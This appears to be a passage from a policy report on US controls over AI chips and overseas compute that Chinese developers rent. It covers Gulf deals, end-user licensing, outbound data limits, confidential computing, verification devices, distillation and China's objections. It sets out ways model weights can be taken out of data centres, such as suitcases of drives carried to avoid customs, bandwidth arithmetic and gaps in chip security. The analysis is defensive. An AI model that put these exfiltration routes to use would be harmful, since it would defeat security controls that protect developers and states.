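The Trump administration then moved much faster. In May 2025 it announced a deal to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A separate deal with Saudi Arabia covered more than $80 billion of investment between that country and the United States. CNAS noted in July 2025 that the parties were still working out the security measures. The governments had announced the quantity before settling the conditions, which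 tends to weaken the supplier's position when it later asks for strict ones.

American companies in the Emirates were to manage 400,000 of the chips each year, and G42 was to receive the other 100,000 directly, according to Middle East Eye. The planned split favours hosts that US authorities can reach, much as the November 2026 rule does in Malaysia. In November 2025 Microsoft obtained another licence. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that a Microsoft executive called it a "first step" towards approvals for other American companies and possibly for G42.

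### Approving the operator in advance

Negotiating each shipment is slow, so the Commerce Department also created a scheme that let data-centre companies qualify once and then import chips without separate licences. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided these "validated end users" into two groups. Companies from close allies could apply for universal status, which covered data centres in many countries. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed states could apply for national status, which came with a chip allowance for one country.

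The owner of the chips had to apply, and officials could also demand written assurances from any other company that ran the building or controlled the network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements on ownership, personnel, suppliers and AI-specific cybersecurity. Operators also had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data. Carnegie adds that they had to follow extensive reporting rules. A company with universal status could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country that was not a close ally, and no more than 25 per cent in all such countries together. American companies had to keep most of their chips in the United States.

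The scheme had little time to work because the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within months. The rule's formal repeal presumably ended both categories. The authorisation for data centres predates the rule and may survive in a simpler form. By late 2026, the new end-use control also covered Gulf hosts with large Chinese tenants.

No Chinese company could ever have qualified as a validated end user, but an operator with Chinese tenants might. Officials could approve a Malaysian or Emirati operator on condition that it reported those tenants and capped their compute. They would then supervise a limited number of operators instead of investigating every customer themselves.

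### How is China different?

| Case | Quantity | Who checked the users | What a user risked by breaking the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's weather Cray | One computer | Staff at the site | Access to the computer |
| American computers in China, 1996–98 | Hundreds | The exporter, before the sale | Very little in practice |
| Microsoft's chips in the Emirates | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden | Microsoft | Access, and fines for G42 |
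| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Around a million H100-equivalents | The host, if anyone | Until November 2026, usually only what the contract said |

Monitoring was most convincing when there were few machines. In the early 1990s only about 400 Cray computers were in use worldwide, and they were so complicated that buyers needed the manufacturer's help to keep them running. Chinese companies now rent far more chips, but the number of sites may matter more than the number of chips. A million H100-equivalents would fill about 30 clusters the size of Tencent's, and even an agency with a few dozen officers abroad could inspect 30 large data centres. Thousands of small rentals would be much harder to check, as the hundreds of mid-range computers in China were in the 1990s.

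G42 had good reasons to comply. One of its executives described working with American companies, and meeting the conditions that came with them, as "a strategic commercial decision". CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the American aim as offering conditional access to compute to draw undecided states away from Chinese technology. The United States can't hope to win China over this way, because China is competing with it to build the most capable models. A Chinese developer that complied for years would still be a rival, and American politicians might want to cut it off because it was doing well, so it has less reason than G42 to expect that compliance will earn it more chips.

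China's record on inspections is also discouraging, although the United States shares the blame. China resisted visits for years, but American companies still sold it more computers. Any buyer would have learned that it could refuse inspectors and still get computers. A host outside China is in a weaker position to refuse, because it needs new chips and its own government may want to stay on good terms with Washington.

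The Indian case is a poor guide to how quickly China could develop domestic substitutes. India needed only $10 million because it could buy a mass-market processor. US rules now cover advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company can't legally buy B200s to build its own cluster. China has to design and manufacture its own processors, which is much harder, but it has far more money and engineers than India had.

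## What could leak, and to whom?

A Chinese developer that loses access to a rented cluster keeps every model it has copied out, whereas India's weather service would have kept only old forecasts if it had lost access to its Cray. A host may also learn how its tenant trains models, a tenant may gain access to the work of the host or other customers, and a verifier may learn more than its checks require. These leaks harm different parties, and a safeguard against one can make another harder to prevent.

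### The tenant takes its model home

Chinese companies routinely rent chips overseas for training, which needs the most compute, and then answer users' queries from data centres in China. People in the data-centre business told the magazine Caijing that this approach, "train abroad, run inference at home", had become a common compromise, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. It works only if the model's weights can cross the border, and since the US repealed its control on weights, no American export category has specifically covered them.

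Some developers have carried the files by hand. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and bring the models back (Fortune, 2025). They packed the drives in four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. They returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including model weights, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*.

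Over a network, the time needed depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit a second, it leaves the building in:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about nine days.

Real models can be more compact than this. Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 4.5 bits per weight. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot put the weights online for anyone to download, along with a technical report and three of its training tools.

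In November, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the United States announced its new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Losing those chips may delay K3's successor but does not affect K3 itself.

### Limiting what leaves the building

A host can slow such transfers by capping outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that by network, whatever method they used. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such a cap in 2025 to protect its own weights. It limits the rate of outgoing traffic, so a thief would need a long time to extract a model and security staff would be more likely to notice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard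 for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, proposes enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the theft.

This burdens ordinary users, who share the same connection. The table assumes that a model writes 200 characters a second for each user, and it leaves out compression and network overheads.

| Outbound limit | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move Kimi K3 | Users who can receive text at once |
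|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 days | 6,250 |
| 250 kilobits a second | 1 year | 19 months | 156 |

A small text service could run on 10 megabits a second, but a few video streams would use all of it. The limit would also hamper a developer that trains one model in several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues propose that such developers move large files between sites on encrypted drives, but concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible.

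Developers can reduce the cost by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses much better than weights do, so a host could compress users' answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. For the most capable models, it suggests having the model answer only very short questions from a weaker model outside, which would then write the full text for the user.

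These schemes protect a developer from thieves, but they are harder to use against a tenant that wants to take its own model. A thief at Anthropic would have to crowd out paying customers or hide among their traffic, but a tenant controls all its own traffic and could stop serving users for nine days to send only weights. To prevent the tenant from sending out a terabyte within a year, the host would have to limit the connection to about 250 kilobits a second, and the tenant could hardly run a business at that speed.

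The method also depends on the model being much bigger than anything the tenant legitimately needs to send. A tenant that fine-tunes an open model may need to export only its changes, since it can download the original elsewhere. With common fine-tuning methods, the changes can be less than a hundredth of the model's size. Ten gigabytes of changes would pass through the 10-megabit-per-second limit in 2.2 hours.

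The host would also have to stop the tenant's engineers from carrying storage out of the building, because a one-terabyte drive on a six-hour flight moves data at an average of 370 megabits a second. These weaknesses make an outbound limit better suited to holding a model back for a few weeks, while an outside tester examines it, than to keeping it in the building permanently.

### Locking weights to approved chips

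Another approach is to let a model's weights leave but make them unusable elsewhere. Baker and colleagues mention chips that would encrypt the weights so that only other chips with the same protection could decrypt them. A developer could copy the file to Shanghai but not run it on Huawei chips. If the approved chips also needed a current usage licence, a supplier could withdraw access to the model along with the compute. No existing arrangement allows this.

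A tenant that trains its own model writes the training program, and could have it save an unencrypted copy of the weights. To prevent this, the chip's system software would have to recognise and block the weights, even if the tenant had disguised them as test results. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

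Breaking the lock would also take less work than freeing a cluster from its licence, because breaking a single chip could be enough to decrypt the weights, which the chip's owner could then copy without limit. The lock would therefore be much weaker on chips in China than on chips in a guarded building abroad.

Moonshot would have to stop publishing its weights to accept such a lock. The lock would suit a supplier that wants to share its own models with another state. O'Keefe warned that a state could defect and keep the shared assets, and wants ways of sharing that are useful to the recipient but protect against this. With locked weights, a departing state would be left with an encrypted file. If its chips needed renewed permission to run, it would also have no working hardware.

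### The host looks inside

A tenant's data, code and weights pass through machines that the host controls. On ordinary rented servers, the host's administrators could copy this material from memory or storage, and the host's government could order them to. Renting in a third country may keep American agencies out, but a Malaysian or Japanese host could still copy the material.

How much a developer could lose from a leak depends on how much it already publishes. Moonshot can't be very worried about K3's weights. In August 2026 it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about running K3 on their clouds, and wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). It would have more reason to worry about an unreleased model, its training data, or records showing where the data came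 from. If a developer had trained on an American model's answers in breach of the provider's terms, the files on its rented servers might prove it.

The main technical defence is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps a job encrypted everywhere outside its protected area. The tenant uses remote attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine and running the expected software, then sends it encrypted data. The chip decrypts the data only for the calculation and encrypts the results before they pass back through the host's server, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets nothing readable.

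Thiergart and colleagues describe several gaps in today's products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the AI chip's work. Vendors also don't design against physical attacks, although the host has the machines in its own building. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC doesn't rely on the main processor for protection, but chip companies take years to develop new security features.

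Confidential computing therefore protects a tenant reasonably well against a curious administrator but much less well against an intelligence agency with access to the building. A Chinese tenant would also have to trust the chip's American manufacturer. If a US agency persuaded Nvidia to sign firmware with a hidden back door, the chip would still pass attestation against Nvidia's own reference values. The tenant can limit these risks by keeping its most sensitive data and experiments in China and renting only for work whose exposure it could tolerate.

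Encryption also makes it harder for the host to enforce conditions. If the host can't read its tenant's files, it can't use them to check whether the tenant is training a recommender system or a language model. It can still count chip-hours, measure power and limit outgoing data when jobs are encrypted. But to show that a job was not military, the tenant would have to reveal some of what confidential computing was meant to hide.

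### The tenant looks around

A tenant in a large cloud may be close to secrets worth stealing. The most valuable would be unreleased American models and the methods used to train them. If the tenant shares a machine with another customer, it might pick up traces of that customer's work from small differences in timing or from unwiped memory. It might also recruit one of the host's support engineers, or use its account to try to break into the host's internal systems.

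This is a drawback of using the hosts that otherwise give Washington the most control, because Google's and Microsoft's clouds also run leading American models. A Chinese tenant has less to find in a building that contains only chips rented by other companies.

US officials' public accusations against Moonshot in 2026 concerned banned chips and distillation (covered below), not spying on another customer in the same data centre. The risk lies mostly in what a well-funded state could do. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of published research. Their task force hopes AI developers can protect against such an attack by 2028 or 2029. In 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, but these were mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers.

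The simplest precaution is to put tenants from excluded states in separate buildings. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a developer's most valuable models on isolated networks, each within a single facility. A tenant with 10,000 chips needs much of a data centre to itself anyway, so separation would add little to its costs. Separation would be expensive for a start-up renting 50 chips, because cloud companies keep prices down by moving spare capacity between customers.

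A separate building helps less if the host runs it with the same staff and central systems for logins and software updates. An engineer who can reset a password in Johor may also be able to reset one in Virginia. For sites that hold frontier models, Thiergart and colleagues want detailed vetting, two people present whenever anyone enters the most sensitive areas, and two approvals for critical operations. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A host could also apply some of these rules to its Chinese tenants' sites, but applying them first to the sites that hold the American models those tenants might try to steal would do more good.

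### The verifier learns too much

Checking a training run can expose more than hosting it does, because a verifier may ask for the code, data and weights together. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the developer declares all three, including 1,800 hourly copies of the weights. An inspector who took the last copy would have the finished model, and a competitor could learn from the code and data how to train the next one. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically refused inspections that might reveal important security secrets.

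Letting only the verdict leave the jointly secured computer is the most extreme form of outbound limit. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, which is too few to reconstruct the weights of the 8-trillion-bit model in the worked example.

A few bits can still be damaging if the verifier chooses the questions. "Did the training data include reports from this laboratory?" takes one bit to answer, and that answer might be more useful to an intelligence agency than the weights. The two sides therefore have to agree on the tests in advance. Baker and colleagues also propose that both sides vet any device that intercepts data between chips, because a device that can read a whole cluster's traffic could be used for spying if it could also send that data out.

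Neither side will want to rely on a checking device that the other designed. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect such flaws to be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences. They suggest three ways around this:

- The two sides design the device together and justify every choice to each other.
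- Each side makes its own security processor, all data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ.
- Each side builds the protective enclosure for the other's chips, so that both want enclosures that are hard to break.

In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the second option might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which a supplier could probably afford. But the two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one side's enclosure inside the other's. The third option could work for the enclosure but not for the processor that checks operating licences, because whoever designed that processor could hide a way to switch off the other side's chips.

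No such device exists yet, so a supplier that wants to start soon would do best to ask for information that reveals little, such as chip-hours, power use and the results of agreed tests. A competitor could still estimate the size of the developer's training runs from these figures, so a licence should also specify who may see them.

### Distillation needs answers, not chips

Much of the American complaint about Chinese AI in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. The developer needs an account with the stronger model, its own or someone else's, but not access to the chips or weights behind it. A rental ban therefore does not prevent distillation, and a Chinese tenant with 10,000 B200s cannot distil an American model unless it can also query that model.

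Distillation involves very little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. Even at 10 kilobytes each, all of them would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second limit in under a minute and a half. A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop this would block ordinary customers, so developers have to prevent distillation by checking accounts and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

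In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, as Stan reports in *White House* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering and better algorithms.

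There is some evidence that distillation matters. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.AI's overdue model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI evidently wanted American models' answers as well as chips, which fits AsiaOne's account that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced compute.

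The two problems overlap if a tenant whose licence forbids it to remove its weights distils its own model instead. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 4 gigabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry in under an hour, and the traffic would look much like ordinary service to users. The tenant could then train a smaller model on those answers in China. That model would probably be weaker than the original, but cutting off the tenant's access to the rented compute could not disable it.

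## Why might an excluded state refuse the offer?

Before accepting compute on American terms, the Chinese government would want to know how much power the arrangement gave the United States over Chinese AI. Its foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for American attempts to regulate dealings between foreigners, such as a Shanghai company and its Malaysian host.

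However, Beijing was objecting to the loss of rented compute. Global Times reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries". Neither ministry suggested that Chinese companies should stop renting compute.

### The supplier could switch it off

American technology companies have cut off foreign customers before, mostly because of sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, a few days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns about 49 per cent of the refiner. India had not joined the sanctions and Nayara had paid for its licences, so Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services after about a week.

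Two months earlier the Associated Press had reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

Both customers lost office software, which other companies can supply. A developer that lost 10,000 B200s halfway through a training run would find it much harder to replace them.

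A tenant can also lose its chips because of what its host has allegedly done. Speedmatrix, which the United States put on the Entity List with Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). The Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa, 2026).

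US rules can suddenly restrict a cloud tenant because of who owns it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they together owned at least 50 per cent of. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan writes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China announced its own controls ten days later. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

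The United States could shut down only part of China's AI industry by cutting off remote access. IFP estimates that remote access supplies 24 per cent of China's AI compute. The chips already in China would keep working, so the few companies that train their best models abroad face most of the risk.

### The supplier could watch

Chinese developers seem to avoid American hosts partly because they fear surveillance. Even a provider that does not read its customers' files can learn a lot about them. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft checked its own business records, which it said it could do without looking at the customer's content, and found support for parts of the report. In September it shut off some of the storage and AI services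 that the Israeli defence ministry was using.

This is roughly what American officials would want a host to do about a Chinese tenant with a secret military project, although journalists had to alert Microsoft first. Chinese officials would notice that a private American company had investigated a foreign army's intelligence service and acted on the result without a court order. (According to the Guardian, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of its first article, so the cut-off came too late to stop it from keeping them.)

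### The chip could hide a back door

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

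Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors in a 5 August post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a hidden control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished hardware back doors from features such as "find my phone", which are optional software that the user controls.

The Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any evidence of a back door, but Nvidia could not easily have proved that there was none. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so an investigator who finds nothing suspicious may have missed something.

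Reber's distinction has also become harder to maintain now that Nvidia plans to require some overseas cloud companies to use its location tool. The tool is still software, but a company that has to install it to satisfy its supplier does not really control it. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Chinese officials will be able to cite a US law that requires some form of tracking.

Chips with a usage licence would openly contain a mechanism for stopping them. The buyer would have to decide whether the mechanism did only what the supplier described, and whether the supplier would use it only for the agreed reasons.

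### Imports could hold back domestic chipmakers

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the United States was selling weaker chips to China to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing has been trying to prevent that. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. When the United States then offered the H200, Beijing's response was lukewarm, and Tan wrote in May 2026 that China was reportedly considering import restrictions of its own.

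An excluded state might refuse the offer to keep customers for its own chipmakers, which need them to pay for the next design and find the faults in the present one. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt and retest their code before they can use Huawei chips. The longer they stay with Nvidia, the more code they will have to convert.

American chip sales could be large enough to affect whether China refuses the offer. ChinaTalk estimates that the 2 million H200s that the January 2026 rule might allow would have more processing power than all the AI chips inside China combined.

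However, imports do little immediate harm to a domestic chipmaker that already sells everything it can make. If Huawei has no more chips to offer ByteDance this year, an H200 order takes no business from Huawei. Beijing could also require buyers of foreign chips to buy domestic ones too. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials had discussed requiring a certain proportion of Chinese chips with every H200 order. This would protect Chinese chipmakers' sales while still letting developers buy the faster H200.

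### Inspection would run one way

Under both the January rule and the sample licence, American officials could check on Chinese companies, but no Chinese official could inspect an American data centre.

China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that it supports dialogue and cooperation on AI on the basis of "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit". China might therefore object to an offer that subjects it to inspection but not the United States. One-sided inspection is defensible if the United States only wants to keep its chips away from the Chinese army, just as a bank can inspect its borrowers' accounts without showing them its own. It is harder to justify if the purpose is to prevent AI accidents, because American developers have the most capable models and could cause such an accident themselves.

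Each government also asks the other to trust its companies. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry objected that Chinese companies had consistently provided safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Nvidia had given China a similar assurance about its H20 chip.

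### Why Chinese companies rent anyway

Chinese companies have rented around a million H100-equivalents abroad despite these risks, but a developer may reasonably accept a risk that its government would not. If ByteDance loses a cluster in Malaysia, it keeps the models it has trained and can look for another host. The government has to consider what would happen if every developer lost its foreign compute in the same month. It also cares more than ByteDance does about whether Huawei has a competitive chip in 2030.

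The objections also apply unequally to different arrangements:

| Objection | Buying H200s | Renting abroad | Owning chips with a usage licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier could switch it off | Only future deliveries | Yes, as fast as the host complies | Yes, when the licence expires |
| The supplier could watch | Only through declarations or a back door | Yes, through the host | Yes, through the chip's reports |
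| The chip could hide a back door | Yes | Yes, but the host already controls the machine | Yes, and its security processor could too |
| Domestic chipmakers could suffer | Lost sales and continued use of CUDA | Mostly continued use of CUDA | Lost sales and continued use of CUDA |
| Inspection would run one way | Possible checks in China | Mostly checks on the host | Regular checks in China |

Renting leaves a developer most exposed to a sudden cut-off, but it doesn't bring suspect hardware or American inspectors into China, or fill Chinese data centres with Nvidia chips. This may be why Beijing has defended rental while discouraging purchases. It could treat rented compute as a temporary supplement and still reserve the domestic market for Huawei. Chips with a usage licence raise all five objections, so China would probably find them the least acceptable of the three options.

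### China's draft controls on placing models abroad

Beijing has also begun to set its own conditions on the use of foreign compute. In October 2026 it published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry said the deciding factor is whether a restricted technology moves out of China.

Suppose a Beijing developer has trained a model containing restricted technology and wants to run it on a Malaysian host's chips for customers in Jakarta. Copying the model to Malaysia would count as a technology export and require a Chinese licence. If the developer put the model in its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk more manageable, it could get a licence automatically. Its customers in Jakarta could then use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface without another licence, because the controls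 don't cover online access.

The ministry did not say whether chips rented from a foreign company could count as the developer's own cloud. A strict reading would favour Chinese companies that build data centres abroad. The draft offers them automatic licences for technology they send to data centres they both build and operate. But the United States presumes denial when a Chinese company applies to own advanced chips in a third country, so each government favours the arrangement that gives it more control.

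China's draft export controls would stop some models from going abroad at all. They would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). American officials might welcome the ban, since it would keep some of China's military AI off rented chips.

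The effect on training is less clear. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor and brings the weights home is importing them. But it first has to send its training code to Johor, which could need an export licence if the code contains restricted technology. The same could apply if a verifier outside China asked to see the code. Even if another government had allowed a developer to use the chips, the developer might then need China's permission to prove that it had used them properly.

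Beijing's rules would make publishing a model easier, because open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and technology that is already public would be exempt. The sample licence would forbid a developer to publish weights before an outside test. A Chinese developer could obey both sets of rules by waiting for the test, but Beijing's would give it a reason to publish.

The draft was open for comment until 15 November 2026. Until the final list takes effect, a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them for overseas use.

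### What host countries object to

A Malaysian data centre with a large Chinese tenant may soon depend on licences from both Washington and Beijing. Malaysia has economic reasons to avoid offending either government. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore contributed around 38 billion each.

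Mustaffa quotes a property consultant who expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project guessed that up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity might never materialise. His reason, which is plausible, was that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients.

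Malaysia's public position is mixed. Its trade minister told data centres to comply with the new rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule applies to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026).

Malaysia's Prime Minister, Anwar Ibrahim, wants to keep American investment without letting the United States choose his country's other investors. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. But he would not let the United States stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking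 about manufacturing, whereas the November rule concerns who uses the chips in data centres, so his speech does not show whether Malaysia would protect a Chinese cloud tenant.

### Remedies and what they cost the supplier

The two governments could agree on a host in a third country that would cut off a tenant only if an independent panel found a breach. The host would find it difficult to stay neutral. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's government quickly told data centres to drop the listed companies. US law also applies to American chips wherever they are, and a host needs more chips every few years. Washington would therefore have to promise not to punish the host for following the panel's decisions. It would then lose the power to end a rental on its own, even in a crisis, when it might have secret evidence it could not show the panel.

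**Jointly designed or duplicated hardware.** Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan. They doubt existing commercial designs would be secure enough, partly because chip companies rush to release new products. The supplier would have to accept delay, explain its defences to a likely attacker and give up any secret access. China's draft may help a little, because it offers automatic licences for technology that companies share while helping to write international standards.

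With duplicated security processors, a back door in one could not be used to secretly send out data or approve a forbidden job, because the other processor would also have to approve the action. But either side could still stop the chip by having its processor withhold approval. Duplication therefore protects better against spying than against a shutdown. It also somewhat reduces the supplier's control, because China's processor could block any report that the supplier wanted from the chip.

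A tenant given three months' notice before losing its chips can save its work, look for a new host and finish what it was doing. With 30 days' notice, a tenant with 10,000 B200s could perform another 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. With 180 days' notice, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations with seven weeks left over. The supplier could reduce the risk of a tenant finishing a training run this way by giving long notice for running finished models and very short notice for training. A hospital or bank that used a Chinese model would then have time to move, and the supplier could still stop a training run soon after suspecting a violation. The host would still have to distinguish training from running finished models.

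An excluded state might refuse because it wants access that nobody can retract. To address this, the supplier could sell the developer a small number of chips outright and rent it the rest. If a developer owned 1,000 B200s and rented 9,000, it could keep serving its customers if a dispute ended the rental, but a 10²⁶-operation run on its own chips would take about three and a half years. The supplier would lose all control over the 1,000 chips, which an army could use to run models it already had. Losing the rental would also hurt the developer less, so the threat to end it would be less effective.

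Inspection could run both ways, as it did under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors monitored one at Magna in Utah. An equivalent for AI would let China check American developers' large training runs, just as the United States checked Chinese developers'. This would answer the complaint that one-sided inspection is unfair and make the arrangement more useful for safety. But Chinese officials would learn how much compute American companies were using and when to expect their next models, and a careless procedure could reveal more. American developers would also have to follow whatever limits the two sides agreed.

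A modest reciprocal arrangement might begin with both sides reporting chip-hours and test results for their largest training runs. Even that would be a big change for the United States, which has so far treated conditions on compute as something to impose on others.

A supplier that offered a neutral host, six months' notice and a guaranteed supply of chips together would have little leverage left. If it offered none of these remedies, Chinese developers might still rent from it, but they would have good reason to regularly copy their model weights elsewhere and keep looking for another source of compute.

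### Would Russia or Iran answer differently?

Russia and Iran have no chipmaker comparable to Huawei, so they have less reason than China to worry about harm to domestic producers and more reason to fear being cut off. In 2024 Microsoft began suspending cloud products for Russian organisations because of European sanctions, and US sanctions already bar American companies from providing most services to Iran.

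American companies would also gain much less from these smaller markets, so Washington would have little commercial reason to make an exception. Russia or Iran might prefer to rent from Chinese companies once those companies have chips to spare. But Aarne and Petrie think that if the United States and China built chips with duplicated security processors, countries outside both blocs could trust those chips too, as long as they believed the United States and China would not collude.
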